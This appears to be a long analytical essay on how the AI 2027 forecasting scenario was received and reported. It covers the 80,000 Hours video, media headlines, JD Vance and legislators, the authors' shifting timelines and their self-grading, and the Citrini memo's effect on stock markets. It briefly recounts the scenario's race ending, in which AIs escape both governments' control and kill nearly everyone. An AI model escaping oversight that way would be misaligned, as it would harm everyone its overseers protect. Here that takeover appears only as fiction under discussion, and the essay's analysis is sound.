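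It is less clear whether the year helped attract viewers. The BBC put "AI2027" in its title, but 80,000 Hours left the year out of its video's title, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, and still got millions of views. The video's makers explain this by saying that people keep watching a story to find out what happens. This suggests that the plot mattered more than the date, although nobody has tried the same video with the year removed.

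### What viewers did next

80,000 Hours admitted that it had no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed anyone's behaviour. About 197,000 people subscribed to the channel, roughly one for every 45 views. The other evidence is anecdotal. For instance, someone who had been interviewing important people told the team that AI 2027 was the one thing that had "cut through".

A reader who evaluates animal charities asked what the team was aiming for, since reaching a large audience is different from changing what happens. The retrospective's author agreed, and said the team had no final measure of success and didn't know how much impact it was having. The team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned, but wasn't sure what. It later said it could have made the next steps clearer, and it built a web page to help people choose one.

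The figure of 11 cents an hour is therefore a poor measure of value. 80,000 Hours guessed that an hour of watching was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour reading its website, because viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and probably engage less deeply. On those assumptions, the equivalent of one reading hour cost between 33 cents and $33. The organisation thought even the higher figure compared well with its other programmes. But reading hours are also only a proxy for its real goal of getting people to do useful work.

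The 80,000 Hours video also offered viewers a route to a new career, through links to the organisation's job board. Soon after the launch, a visitor found that three of the top five openings there were at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several people objected to sending alarmed viewers to work for the companies building the technology. 80,000 Hours replied that it does not list jobs at those companies that involve making AI more capable, and tries to list only those that can contribute to safety. Nobody has published figures on how many viewers applied for jobs.

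### What happened to the caveats

The warnings about uncertainty on AI 2027's website got thinner as other people passed the story on.

80,000 Hours was fairly careful when it announced the video. In its newsletter *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, it told subscribers that the scenario deserved attention "even if you don't end up buying all its claims", and that the video included some criticisms. Its reasons for taking AI 2027 seriously were Kokotajlo's record from 2021, Lifland's standing as a forecaster, and the research and war games behind the story. These are mostly reasons to trust the authors, and they don't show how likely the events are.

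One critic complained that the video didn't tell viewers what they most needed to know, that the scenario depends heavily on its authors' intuitions and that the structure of their model largely determined its result, whatever the data. The scenario also relied on METR's graph of time horizons, which has its own critics. The critic also thought the video implied far more agreement among experts than there was, and cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought existing approaches were unlikely or very unlikely to scale up to AGI.

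The point about intuition is the strongest. The authors' note about it came five months later, so the video's makers would have had to work it out from the timelines supplement or titotal's critique. The point about METR is overstated, because Lifland gave more weight to his other method, which started from a different benchmark. The survey question was about existing approaches, but the companies in AI 2027 also find new ones. Still, 76% is a large majority, and someone who had just watched 40 minutes about superintelligence would probably be surprised by it.

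The placement of caveats in a video also matters. If the average view covered 29% of this one, at least four in ten views must have ended before the halfway point, since the average would otherwise be higher. Those viewers would have missed anything the makers said in the second half.

The team chose a story partly because it thought strangers would need more trust to sit through an argument about existential risk. One reader had the opposite intuition, that specific predictions require more trust than a model with its assumptions spelled out. Both may be right, since people need far less trust to watch a story than to believe it. Matt Reardon also published a critique of the video, complaining mainly that it did not make an argument.

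Journalists had much less room for qualifications. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025 for *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). In his introduction, Douthat told listeners that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us", bringing either a strange utopia or a threat to kill everyone. Six days later, in an interview with JD Vance, he said Kokotajlo had made "prophecies of imminent AI-driven doom". The BBC asked in its title whether the scenario was how AI "might" destroy humanity. More than a year later, Axios' *First look* (2026) described AI 2027 as a report "predicting dire outcomes", although most people survive and become rich in one of its two endings.

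Douthat's introduction and the BBC's title both kept a "may" or a "might". Those words can describe a 5% chance or a 50% one, and without the number, which the headlines left out, readers could not tell which was meant. In China, at least one mainstream media article omitted every event involving China from its timeline of the scenario.

### Vance and the legislators

US Vice President JD Vance is the most senior politician to have said publicly that he read AI 2027. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," he told Douthat in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), adding that he hadn't listened to the podcast.

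Vance's remarks just before that suggest the timeline had not persuaded him. Asked whether AI would bring an economic revolution while he was in office, he pointed to cash machines, which he said had not put bank tellers out of work as people had expected. He thought truck drivers would get more sleep and better wages. When Douthat suggested that this implied a relatively slow pace of change, Vance agreed. In AI 2027, by contrast, AIs take over much of the country's white-collar work by mid-2027.

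Vance was more worried about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots, and about waking up "very soon" in a world without cybersecurity. The second fear resembles part of AI 2027, in which AIs become formidable hackers, but many others were warning about it too.

Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He added that the government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Church would.

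Five weeks later, members of Congress discussed superintelligence in public at *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP about why American AI "must lead". One witness, Beall (2025), said that the country was in two races with China, one for commercial advantage and a less familiar one towards superintelligence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Representative Jill Tokuda responded to this testimony by calling superintelligence one of the largest existential threats the country faced. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, and that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe. In Transformer's view, such remarks would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

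Nothing in those remarks points to AI 2027 in particular, although the timing fits, since it had come out twelve weeks earlier. Tokuda named Beall's testimony as her source, and Aschenbrenner's essay had been circulating for a year.

In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* exchange of January 2026, after the minister described the government's existing work, including its AI Security Institute, a peer mentioned "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027" and asked how the government was preparing. The question shows that AI 2027 had become respectable enough to cite in Parliament, but not that any policy changed.

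### From a mention to a policy

Good evidence that AI 2027 had an effect would be a bill or rule whose sponsors credited the scenario, or an official who changed position after reading it. Vance's interview provides neither. Two months later, the White House published its AI strategy, titled *Winning the AI Race* according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a later congressional hearing. The strategy's three pillars were innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. This doesn't prove that AI 2027 had no influence inside the administration, but it offered little encouragement to anyone who hoped Vance's reading would lead to a slowdown.

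By the time a safety bill gained support in Congress, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, rather than AI 2027, had caught lawmakers' attention. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported that the researcher had "jolted" some of them awake in September 2026 by warning that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bill that, according to Gold's sources, was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The researcher's warning also included a date, though a less precise one than AI 2027's, and it came from someone giving up a job at a leading AI company. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over similar concerns, but a year before he published AI 2027.

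A scenario can have influence that nobody acknowledges, because staff read things their employers never cite and ideas spread after people forget where they got them. The easiest effect to document, though, is on the scenario's own publicity. 80,000 Hours mentioned Vance when introducing the video, and Axios mentioned him again a year later when introducing the authors' next project. His remark became a credential for AI 2027, even though he made it in an interview where he predicted something quite different.

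### Does a race story feed the race?

Some critics think a story built around a race with China will encourage one. A speaker on The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* accused both AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* of "hyperstitioning" the race, which means helping to make it real through fiction. Commenters made a milder version of this complaint about the 80,000 Hours video, objecting to its "US vs. China framing".

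The blogger SE Gyges argued the case at more length in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. SE Gyges wrote that, whatever the authors intended, people broadly took the scenario as a recommendation, and as a warning about China more than about unsafe AI. The race between America and China drives most of the plot. An American AI might share its makers' goals but the Chinese one never does, so making AI safe becomes the same as making sure America wins. SE Gyges suspected that rewriting the text to be more entertaining had made this worse, because the thriller about China distracted from the part about safety.

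Kokotajlo and colleagues had anticipated this objection. A footnote in AI 2027 says that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that the authors "emphatically are not doing this". This makes their intent clear, but the objection is about what readers do in response to the story.

A better defence is that the plot of AI 2027 is a case against racing, since nearly everyone dies in the race ending. China doesn't win in that ending either, because its AI doesn't share its makers' goals. One of SE Gyges's readers drew the obvious lesson that who builds superintelligence first matters much less than whether it is safe.

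But a careful reader could take a more hawkish lesson from the slowdown ending. In it, the United States can stop and rebuild its AI because it has much more computing power than China, and because the president has forced the trailing American companies to sell most of theirs to OpenBrain. A reader who accepted this might conclude that America should extend its lead now so that it has time to be careful later. That policy would look a lot like racing until the slowdown began, and China could not know that it was meant to end in caution.

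Commenters have cited Vance's answer about a pause as evidence both that AI 2027 failed and that it succeeded. SE Gyges thought it showed complete failure, because Vance treated a pause mainly as something that might let China win. Another commenter called it "an immensely positive outcome for any single piece of writing", arguing that Washington had been competing with China for over a decade and by default went faster with any new technology, so it was an achievement that the vice president didn't dismiss a pause outright. The reply was that policymakers who have to choose between pausing and beating China will choose beating China every time.

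The interview supports less than either of them claims. Douthat brought up the arms race in his question, so Vance did not need AI 2027 to make him think of it. Nobody had asked him the same thing on record before he read the scenario, so there is no earlier answer to compare. The fear he described was of China using AI to rule over Americans. In AI 2027's race ending, the AIs escape the control of both governments, so there is no "PRC-mediated AI" for anyone to be enslaved to. Vance either missed the scenario's main warning or did not find it convincing enough to mention. SE Gyges therefore seems right that at least one very important reader came away thinking about China, but there is no good evidence that the story made Vance keener to race than he already was.

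*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the AI 2027 team's fullest answer and is openly a recommendation. Axios reported that it calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI 2027 perhaps showed what "muddling through" without a plan would look like. The new plan relies on a deal between the United States and China. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* called the whole scenario absurd, while saying that the technology wasn't really the problem. This is close to Vance's doubt, and a scenario in which China keeps to a pause won't persuade people who don't believe it would.

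### The Gallup prediction

AI 2027 predicts that only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 polling. Critics such as the host of AI Explained thought this underestimated how angry people would be about AIs that can hack on their own. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the most frightening abilities would stay secret, and that the poll's results are hard to change even on issues that worry many people.

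Public concern about AI has hardly changed so far in Gallup's polling. Its *Most Important Problem* table for 2026 has no separate entry for AI. The nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, got 1% in August and September, after less than half a percent from May to July. The environment and climate change together also got 1%. In a poll of about a thousand people, 1% is about ten people, so the small rise over the summer could easily be chance.

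The prediction could still come true in 2027, but Gallup's number would have to quadruple. If it stays where it is, AI 2027 will have overestimated public attention, and its critics, who expected even more, will have been further off. Gallup's categories could also make the result hard to judge. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI might say "unemployment", which Gallup would not necessarily count under technology.

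The poll is a demanding test because respondents name the problem they put first, and people can worry about AI without ranking it first. Even if all 10 million views of the 80,000 Hours video had come from different American adults, those viewers would make up just under 4% of the adult population. For them alone to produce the predicted figure, nearly all of them would have to rank AI above the economy, immigration and everything else on the list.

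## How AI 2027's forecast dates moved, and how that was reported

In January 2026, newspapers in several countries reported that the man behind AI 2027 had postponed the end of humanity. Since the scenario came out, Kokotajlo had in fact moved his forecast for AGI later by about two and a half years, and Lifland had moved his by about three and a half. They began moving their forecasts earlier again in April 2026, and by November the whole team thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027.

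### The forecasts in order

The team's forecasts cover several milestones. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The team adopted this milestone at the end of 2025 in place of the slightly more demanding superhuman coder. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The team uses AGI to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

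Every date in this table is a median:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
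| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AGI rows come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), in which Lifland also covered forecasts from before the scenario. He put Kokotajlo's median at roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, though he had to infer both from other probabilities. Kokotajlo's median had reached 2027 by December 2022 and stayed there until January 2025. Lifland's own median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 at the end of 2024. The lengthening of timelines in 2025 was small compared with these earlier changes.

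In July 2025, Lifland pushed back his AGI date, partly because of corrections to the original timelines model. He pushed it back again in November because of early results from its replacement, the AI Futures Model, which the team released in December. But in January he forecast that the automated coder would arrive about a year and a half later than the new model predicted. He forecast AGI a year and a half earlier than the model did, because the model left out the possibility that AI would speed up chip production.

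Three months later, the forecast dates moved earlier for the first time. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) moved the three forecasters' dates slightly earlier and added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's middle guess was that AI doubled their speed. He thought an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, and that the gain over unaided work (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028 when counted from August 2026. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time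 nearer three and a half months, which would move the date to November 2027, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead suspected that the employees overestimated how much AI helped them.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him basically the same answer: this one, a second based on revenue, and the older one based on time horizons. The agreement is some evidence for that answer, but he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors admitted that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

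The August update also made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. Some of the forecasters had already assumed this, but the earlier supplementary materials implied the opposite. A small part of any shift in the forecasts between early and late 2026 may therefore come from the new wording.

### The update of November 2026

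The biggest change took less than three months. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put real progress five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

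All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. Their probabilities for AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The simpler extrapolations in the update gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while the full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate.

The update relies heavily on one report about one company. METR itself said it would not be surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and the authors warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thought much of the update was overdue,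 because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months.

### The dispute over the title

In November 2025, a year before that update, Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going somewhat slower than in AI 2027. He said the team's forecasts had already been later than 2027 at publication and had since moved a little later still. His own forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

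In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus treated this as an admission. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus himself complained that the country had built its policy and much of its economy around an idea unsupported by sound analysis, while popular podcasts refused to let him reply. He had earlier called texts like AI 2027 "practically marketing materials" for AI companies.

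Kokotajlo's defence is correct about the record, because Alexander's launch post disclosed the later medians. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024, so he had not chosen a frightening year he didn't believe in. He also liked having the year in the title because it echoed his essay about 2026. The team also considered calling the scenario "What Superintelligence Looks Like", with 2027 in the web address.

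But a busy official is much more likely to remember a title than a launch post on a blog. The AI Futures Project conceded in January that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. It had added its front-page note about modes and medians only on 22 November 2025. The same note could easily have appeared in April, and Krishnan would then have had much less to criticize.

Marcus read far too much into Kokotajlo's post. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, which is barely defensible when Kokotajlo's median is 2030. He then declared that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was", but a median of 2030 leaves plenty of probability that it arrives before the term ends in January 2029. Marcus also gave no example of a government decision that would have been different if AI 2027's title had named a later year.

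### How a coding forecast became the end of the world

In early January 2026, the Guardian reported on the new AI Futures Model under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

Outlets elsewhere in Europe retold it closely. Dnes.bg's Bulgarian version, *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* ("The destruction of humanity by artificial intelligence is postponed"), accurately reported that Kokotajlo's team had named 2027 as its "most likely" guess for the year of fully autonomous coding, and that some of the team had longer timelines. It also said that the team now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and that the new forecast contained no date for the destruction of humanity.

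The later dates were real outputs of the model, but the AI Futures Project objected to the Guardian and other newspapers presenting them as Kokotajlo's view. They came from Lifland's settings, which were the default on the model's website. Kokotajlo's own median for the automated coder was late 2029.

The newspapers also compared two different statistics. The 2027 in the scenario's title was a mode, the single most likely year, whereas the new figures were the dates the model gives for a milestone when every input is set to its median. Such a date can differ a good deal from the median of thousands of simulations, and neither is comparable with a mode. The authors accepted some of the blame because they had not given their new mode much prominence either. They later changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's settings.

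The sentence about extinction was also misleading. The new forecast had no extinction date, but neither did the earlier timelines forecast. The date came from the race ending of the story, where AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. Readers of the retellings could easily conclude that Kokotajlo had withdrawn a prediction of doom.

Some headline writers went further and moved the deaths to 2027. Inc's headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". In Croatia, Bug made the same claim in *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* ("He predicted that AI would destroy humanity by 2027"), with a subheading that Kokotajlo no longer predicted destruction. The headline of tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("AI apocalypse postponed?") also had him warning of the end of the world by 2027, but the article correctly placed the killing in 2030,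 in one possible version of the story.

Retelling and translation introduced new mistakes. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian version, puts the deaths by the middle of the 2030s, while the Bulgarian and Croatian versions put them by the middle of 2030. Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), from Hungary, turned a middle estimate into a lower limit by saying that AI would be able to develop itself in the early 2030s "at the earliest". It also reported Henry Papadatos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, as saying that today's versatile systems had not tried to take over the world. In the other retellings, he says that "AGI" means less now that AI systems are already fairly general.

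The AI Futures Project published its corrections later in January. In the comments under a forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the team said it had written to the contact address of each publication. One publication replied, denying any error in its article. A commenter with experience of such disputes suggested writing directly to the reporters and their editors.

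### Coverage of the shortening

The team's move to shorter timelines in April 2026 seems to have attracted much less attention than its earlier move to longer ones, although it happened faster. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved two and a half years later over nine months, while his median for an automated coder moved a year and a half earlier in three months.

The coverage that did appear came from small specialist sites and was fairly accurate. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) named the milestone, identified the figures as medians and gave both men's old and new dates. Smith's *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, which the site labelled as AI-generated, gave the same details, at least for Kokotajlo, and neither headline mentioned the end of the world.

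Many more people probably heard about the January delay than about its reversal. An editor could reasonably defend the difference in coverage, because a well-known alarmist appearing to back down is bigger news than a quarterly update to a median. The wrong version of the delay has also lasted. On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. He had actually moved it from 2028 to December 2030, and the team had shortened its forecasts twice since then.

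### How the authors graded 2025

Checking whether the predicted events are happening on time is a more demanding test than asking forecasters why they revised their dates, since they can always say that they have learned something. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) tried to measure this for the first nine months of the scenario.

For each numerical prediction, they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means reality is moving as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and $500 billion in October. The story had valuations reaching $500 billion in June, so about two months of story took about six months of real time. That rough count gives a multiplier of around a third, while their own figure was 44%.

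Other results varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the story had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- METR's time horizons moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve that the team had put on its website.

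Lifland and Kokotajlo combined these predictions into one number by grouping related ones into categories and averaging the categories. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average, which they summarized as roughly 65%. Without the grouping, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%.

To see how such a gap can arise, suppose one category has four predictions, all exactly on pace (a score of 1), and another has a single prediction at 0.2. The average of the two categories is 0.6, but the average of the five predictions is 0.84. Grouping keeps four versions of the same success from outweighing one failure, but someone has to decide which predictions belong together. The authors preferred the method that made them look worse, which is mild reassurance that they didn't choose it to flatter their results.

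They judged most of the story's unquantified claims for 2025 to be on pace. For example, AI agents appeared but struggled to find wide use outside programming, as the story predicted.

In July they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of that rise reflects faster progress. But they had also removed old predictions from the list, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the large miss on SWE-bench no longer counted. Without a score for the same list on both dates, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from removing those predictions.

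The authors gave the story's politics lower marks in the August grading. They thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate and the section on mid-2026 less so. As far as they knew, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. They called their forecast of public concern their biggest error, although they wondered whether Gallup's question was a poor way to measure it.

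### Turning a pace into a date

In AI 2027, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts from about January to December 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would start about 32 months after publication (21 ÷ 0.65) and end after about 51, so it would last from December 2027 to June 2029.

| Pace compared with AI 2027 | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
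|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

This assumes that an average of revenue, test scores and computing power helps predict when AI will automate programming, that the same multiplier will apply to events that haven't begun, and that the pace will stay constant. But the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved their 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

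The second assumption is the weakest. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts described AI 2027 as two stories, one in which things carry on fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI then suddenly takes over most white-collar work. Accurate predictions in the first story don't show that the second will happen. Lifland thinks careful observers will find useful evidence before the second story begins, but agrees that it may not be obvious.

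### Checks from outside

The authors chose the predictions, estimated the uncertain values and graded themselves. They published a spreadsheet of the results, so others can dispute particular scores, and some have.

Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmarks and datacentres. The authors had given themselves only 17% on the measure the blogger thought most important, which was how much AI was speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo answered that they had been harsh on themselves. He said they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in April 2025, so the speedup had improved at about the expected rate but had only just reached their original starting point by the end of the year. Even Lifland seems to have found the figure awkward to explain, since he wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a multiplier of 0.83. The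 blogger corrected the post, but the forecast had still missed on this measure, because it depended on the level of the speedup as well as its rate of improvement.

Nine months later, the team's main reason for saying that events had moved ahead of the scenario was much the same quantity that had received the lowest mark in the February grading. It had become the strongest evidence for 2027, which suggests that the average grade had been a poor guide to the part of the forecast that mattered most.

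FutureSearch (2025) revisited the forecast after six months and defended a slower timeline. FutureSearch had supplied the slowest estimates in the original timelines forecast, so it was not a neutral judge.

The most independent check so far points in the opposite direction from the November update. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares AI 2027's curve with OpenAI data on the work its employees give to AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier.

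Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not published anything as detailed, while METR's estimate covered only Anthropic. The two also measured different things. AI could be speeding up research greatly by doing many short tasks under supervision, even if it still fails at most long ones. For a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, AI would have to succeed at long tasks too, and there is little sign in OpenAI's figures that this is close.

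## The Citrini scenario and the stock market

The Citrini memo seemed to have a measurable effect within a day, whereas AI 2027's influence on policy is hard to find even a year and a half later. The memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini, 2026), described an economy that collapses because AI works as well as its investors hope. It came out on Sunday 22 February 2026. On Monday the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies lost more than 800 points, and shares in several companies named in the memo fell much further than the market.

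Citrini Research belongs to James Van Geelen, a former Los Angeles paramedic. He had become the top finance writer on the newsletter platform Substack, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*. His co-author, Alap Shah, is an AI entrepreneur and investor who was once an analyst at Citadel, as eFinancialCareers reported in *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*.

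### A crisis told from 2028

The memo's narrator, writing on 30 June 2028, looks back over the previous two years. The trouble starts with software. By mid-2026, a competent programmer with AI tools can copy the main functions of a commercial product in weeks, so customers get large discounts by threatening to build their own. ServiceNow charges companies for each employee who uses its software, so a client that cuts 15% of its staff also cancels 15% of its licences. ServiceNow then cuts its own staff and spends the savings on AI. These decisions make sense for each company but together make things worse for everyone.

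In the scenario, consumers get AI shopping agents in early 2027. The agents compare every delivery service instead of choosing one out of habit, so DoorDash loses the customers who used it because it was on their home screen. The agents also pay with digital currencies to avoid the 2% to 3% fee on card payments.

In the scenario, layoffs do the most damage. Companies replace office workers with AI, use the savings to buy more AI, and then lay off more people. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and many others like her push down wages for people who already did that kind of work. As all these workers spend less, consumer businesses weaken and cut staff too. The memo uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches households.

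The losses then spread to lenders. Private funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming that subscribers would keep paying. In September 2027 the customer-service company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. Life insurers hold a lot of similar debt, and in November the markets crash. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. Well-paid homeowners are starting to miss mortgage payments. In the memo, this has not yet become a full mortgage crisis, but one would bring the fall in shares to about 57%.

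The preface calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction", and the memo gives no probability. Its ending returns to February 2026 and expresses certainty that some of the scenario won't happen, and equal certainty that AI will keep improving quickly. The second claim is a prediction, though a much vaguer one than the memo's unemployment figure. As with AI 2027, retellings did not consistently keep to the "scenario" label. Lichtenberg called the memo a thought exercise, but also wrote that Citrini "forecasts" layoffs and had "predicted" the end of travel-booking sites.

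### Monday's losses

The S&P 500 fell 1.04% on Monday and the Dow fell 1.66%, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026). The company figures below also draw on Barchart's *Stocks Finish Sharply Lower on Trade Uncertainty and AI Disruption Fears*, SiliconANGLE (2026) and The Edge Singapore.

| Company | Business | Fall on 23 February | Named in the memo? |
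|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | computing | 13.1% | no |
| Datadog | software | over 11% | no |
| Atlassian | software | over 10% | no |
| CrowdStrike | security software | about 10% | no |
| Capital One | credit cards | over 8% | yes |
| American Express | credit cards | 7.2% | yes |
| DoorDash | food delivery | 6.6% | yes |
| KKR and Blackstone | private investment | at least 6% | yes |
| Mastercard | card payments | 5.8% | yes |
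| Visa | card payments | 4.5% | yes |
| ServiceNow | software | over 3% | yes |

The four stocks in the table that fell the most belong to companies the memo doesn't mention. ServiceNow, which is prominent in the memo's scenario, fell the least. Some reporters didn't clearly separate the companies the memo names from those it doesn't. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) said that many stocks named in the memo had tanked, then immediately discussed Datadog, CrowdStrike, Zscaler and IBM, none of which the memo names.

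Investors had plenty of other news to worry about. The Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, and he had responded by threatening a new global tariff of 15%. The European Union and India suspended trade talks with the United States, and tension with Iran was rising. Anthropic announced on Monday that its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Nassim Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan*, warned of bankruptcies among software companies.

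Tariffs can explain why the whole market fell, but they don't explain well which stocks fell most. A tariff raises the cost of imports, so it should hurt shops and phone makers more than a food-delivery app. Yet retailers and Apple were safe havens that day, according to TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*. Delivery, card and private-investment companies have little in common apart from appearing in Citrini's memo. The best evidence that the memo affected their share prices is that they fell by more than the market's 1%.

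The timing is more ambiguous. Citrini and Shah's memo had been out since Sunday afternoon in New York, but Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, noted with surprise that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose. If every investor had read the memo overnight, prices should have dropped at the opening bell, but they may not have read it yet. TheStreet Pro's *More Than Citrini Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now* described it circulating on Wall Street throughout the day. Ruohang Feng, who translated the memo, wrote that it had reportedly drawn more than 20 million views on X in a day.

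Anthropic's announcement better explains IBM's fall, its worst in a single day since 2000, because it came out the same day and concerned a business that IBM in particular depends on. The trading-news service Newsquawk linked IBM's loss to Anthropic, and the memo to payments, software and private credit. The memo may have made investors more likely to panic about the announcement, but nobody can separate the two effects.

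IBM is one of the 30 companies in the Dow, so a product announcement caused some of the index's 800-point fall, which journalists attributed to a piece of fiction. Kanchwala (2026), in *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral*, wrote that the memo "directly contributed" to the sell-off and included IBM among the heavy losers. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more careful, suggesting that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". "Partly" is about right, because the memo probably caused much of the unusual loss in card, delivery and private-investment shares, but very little of IBM's. Either the memo or the product announcement could explain the losses at the other software companies, whose shares had already been falling for weeks. Citrini had written about that earlier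 sell-off on 11 February.

### Citadel's reply

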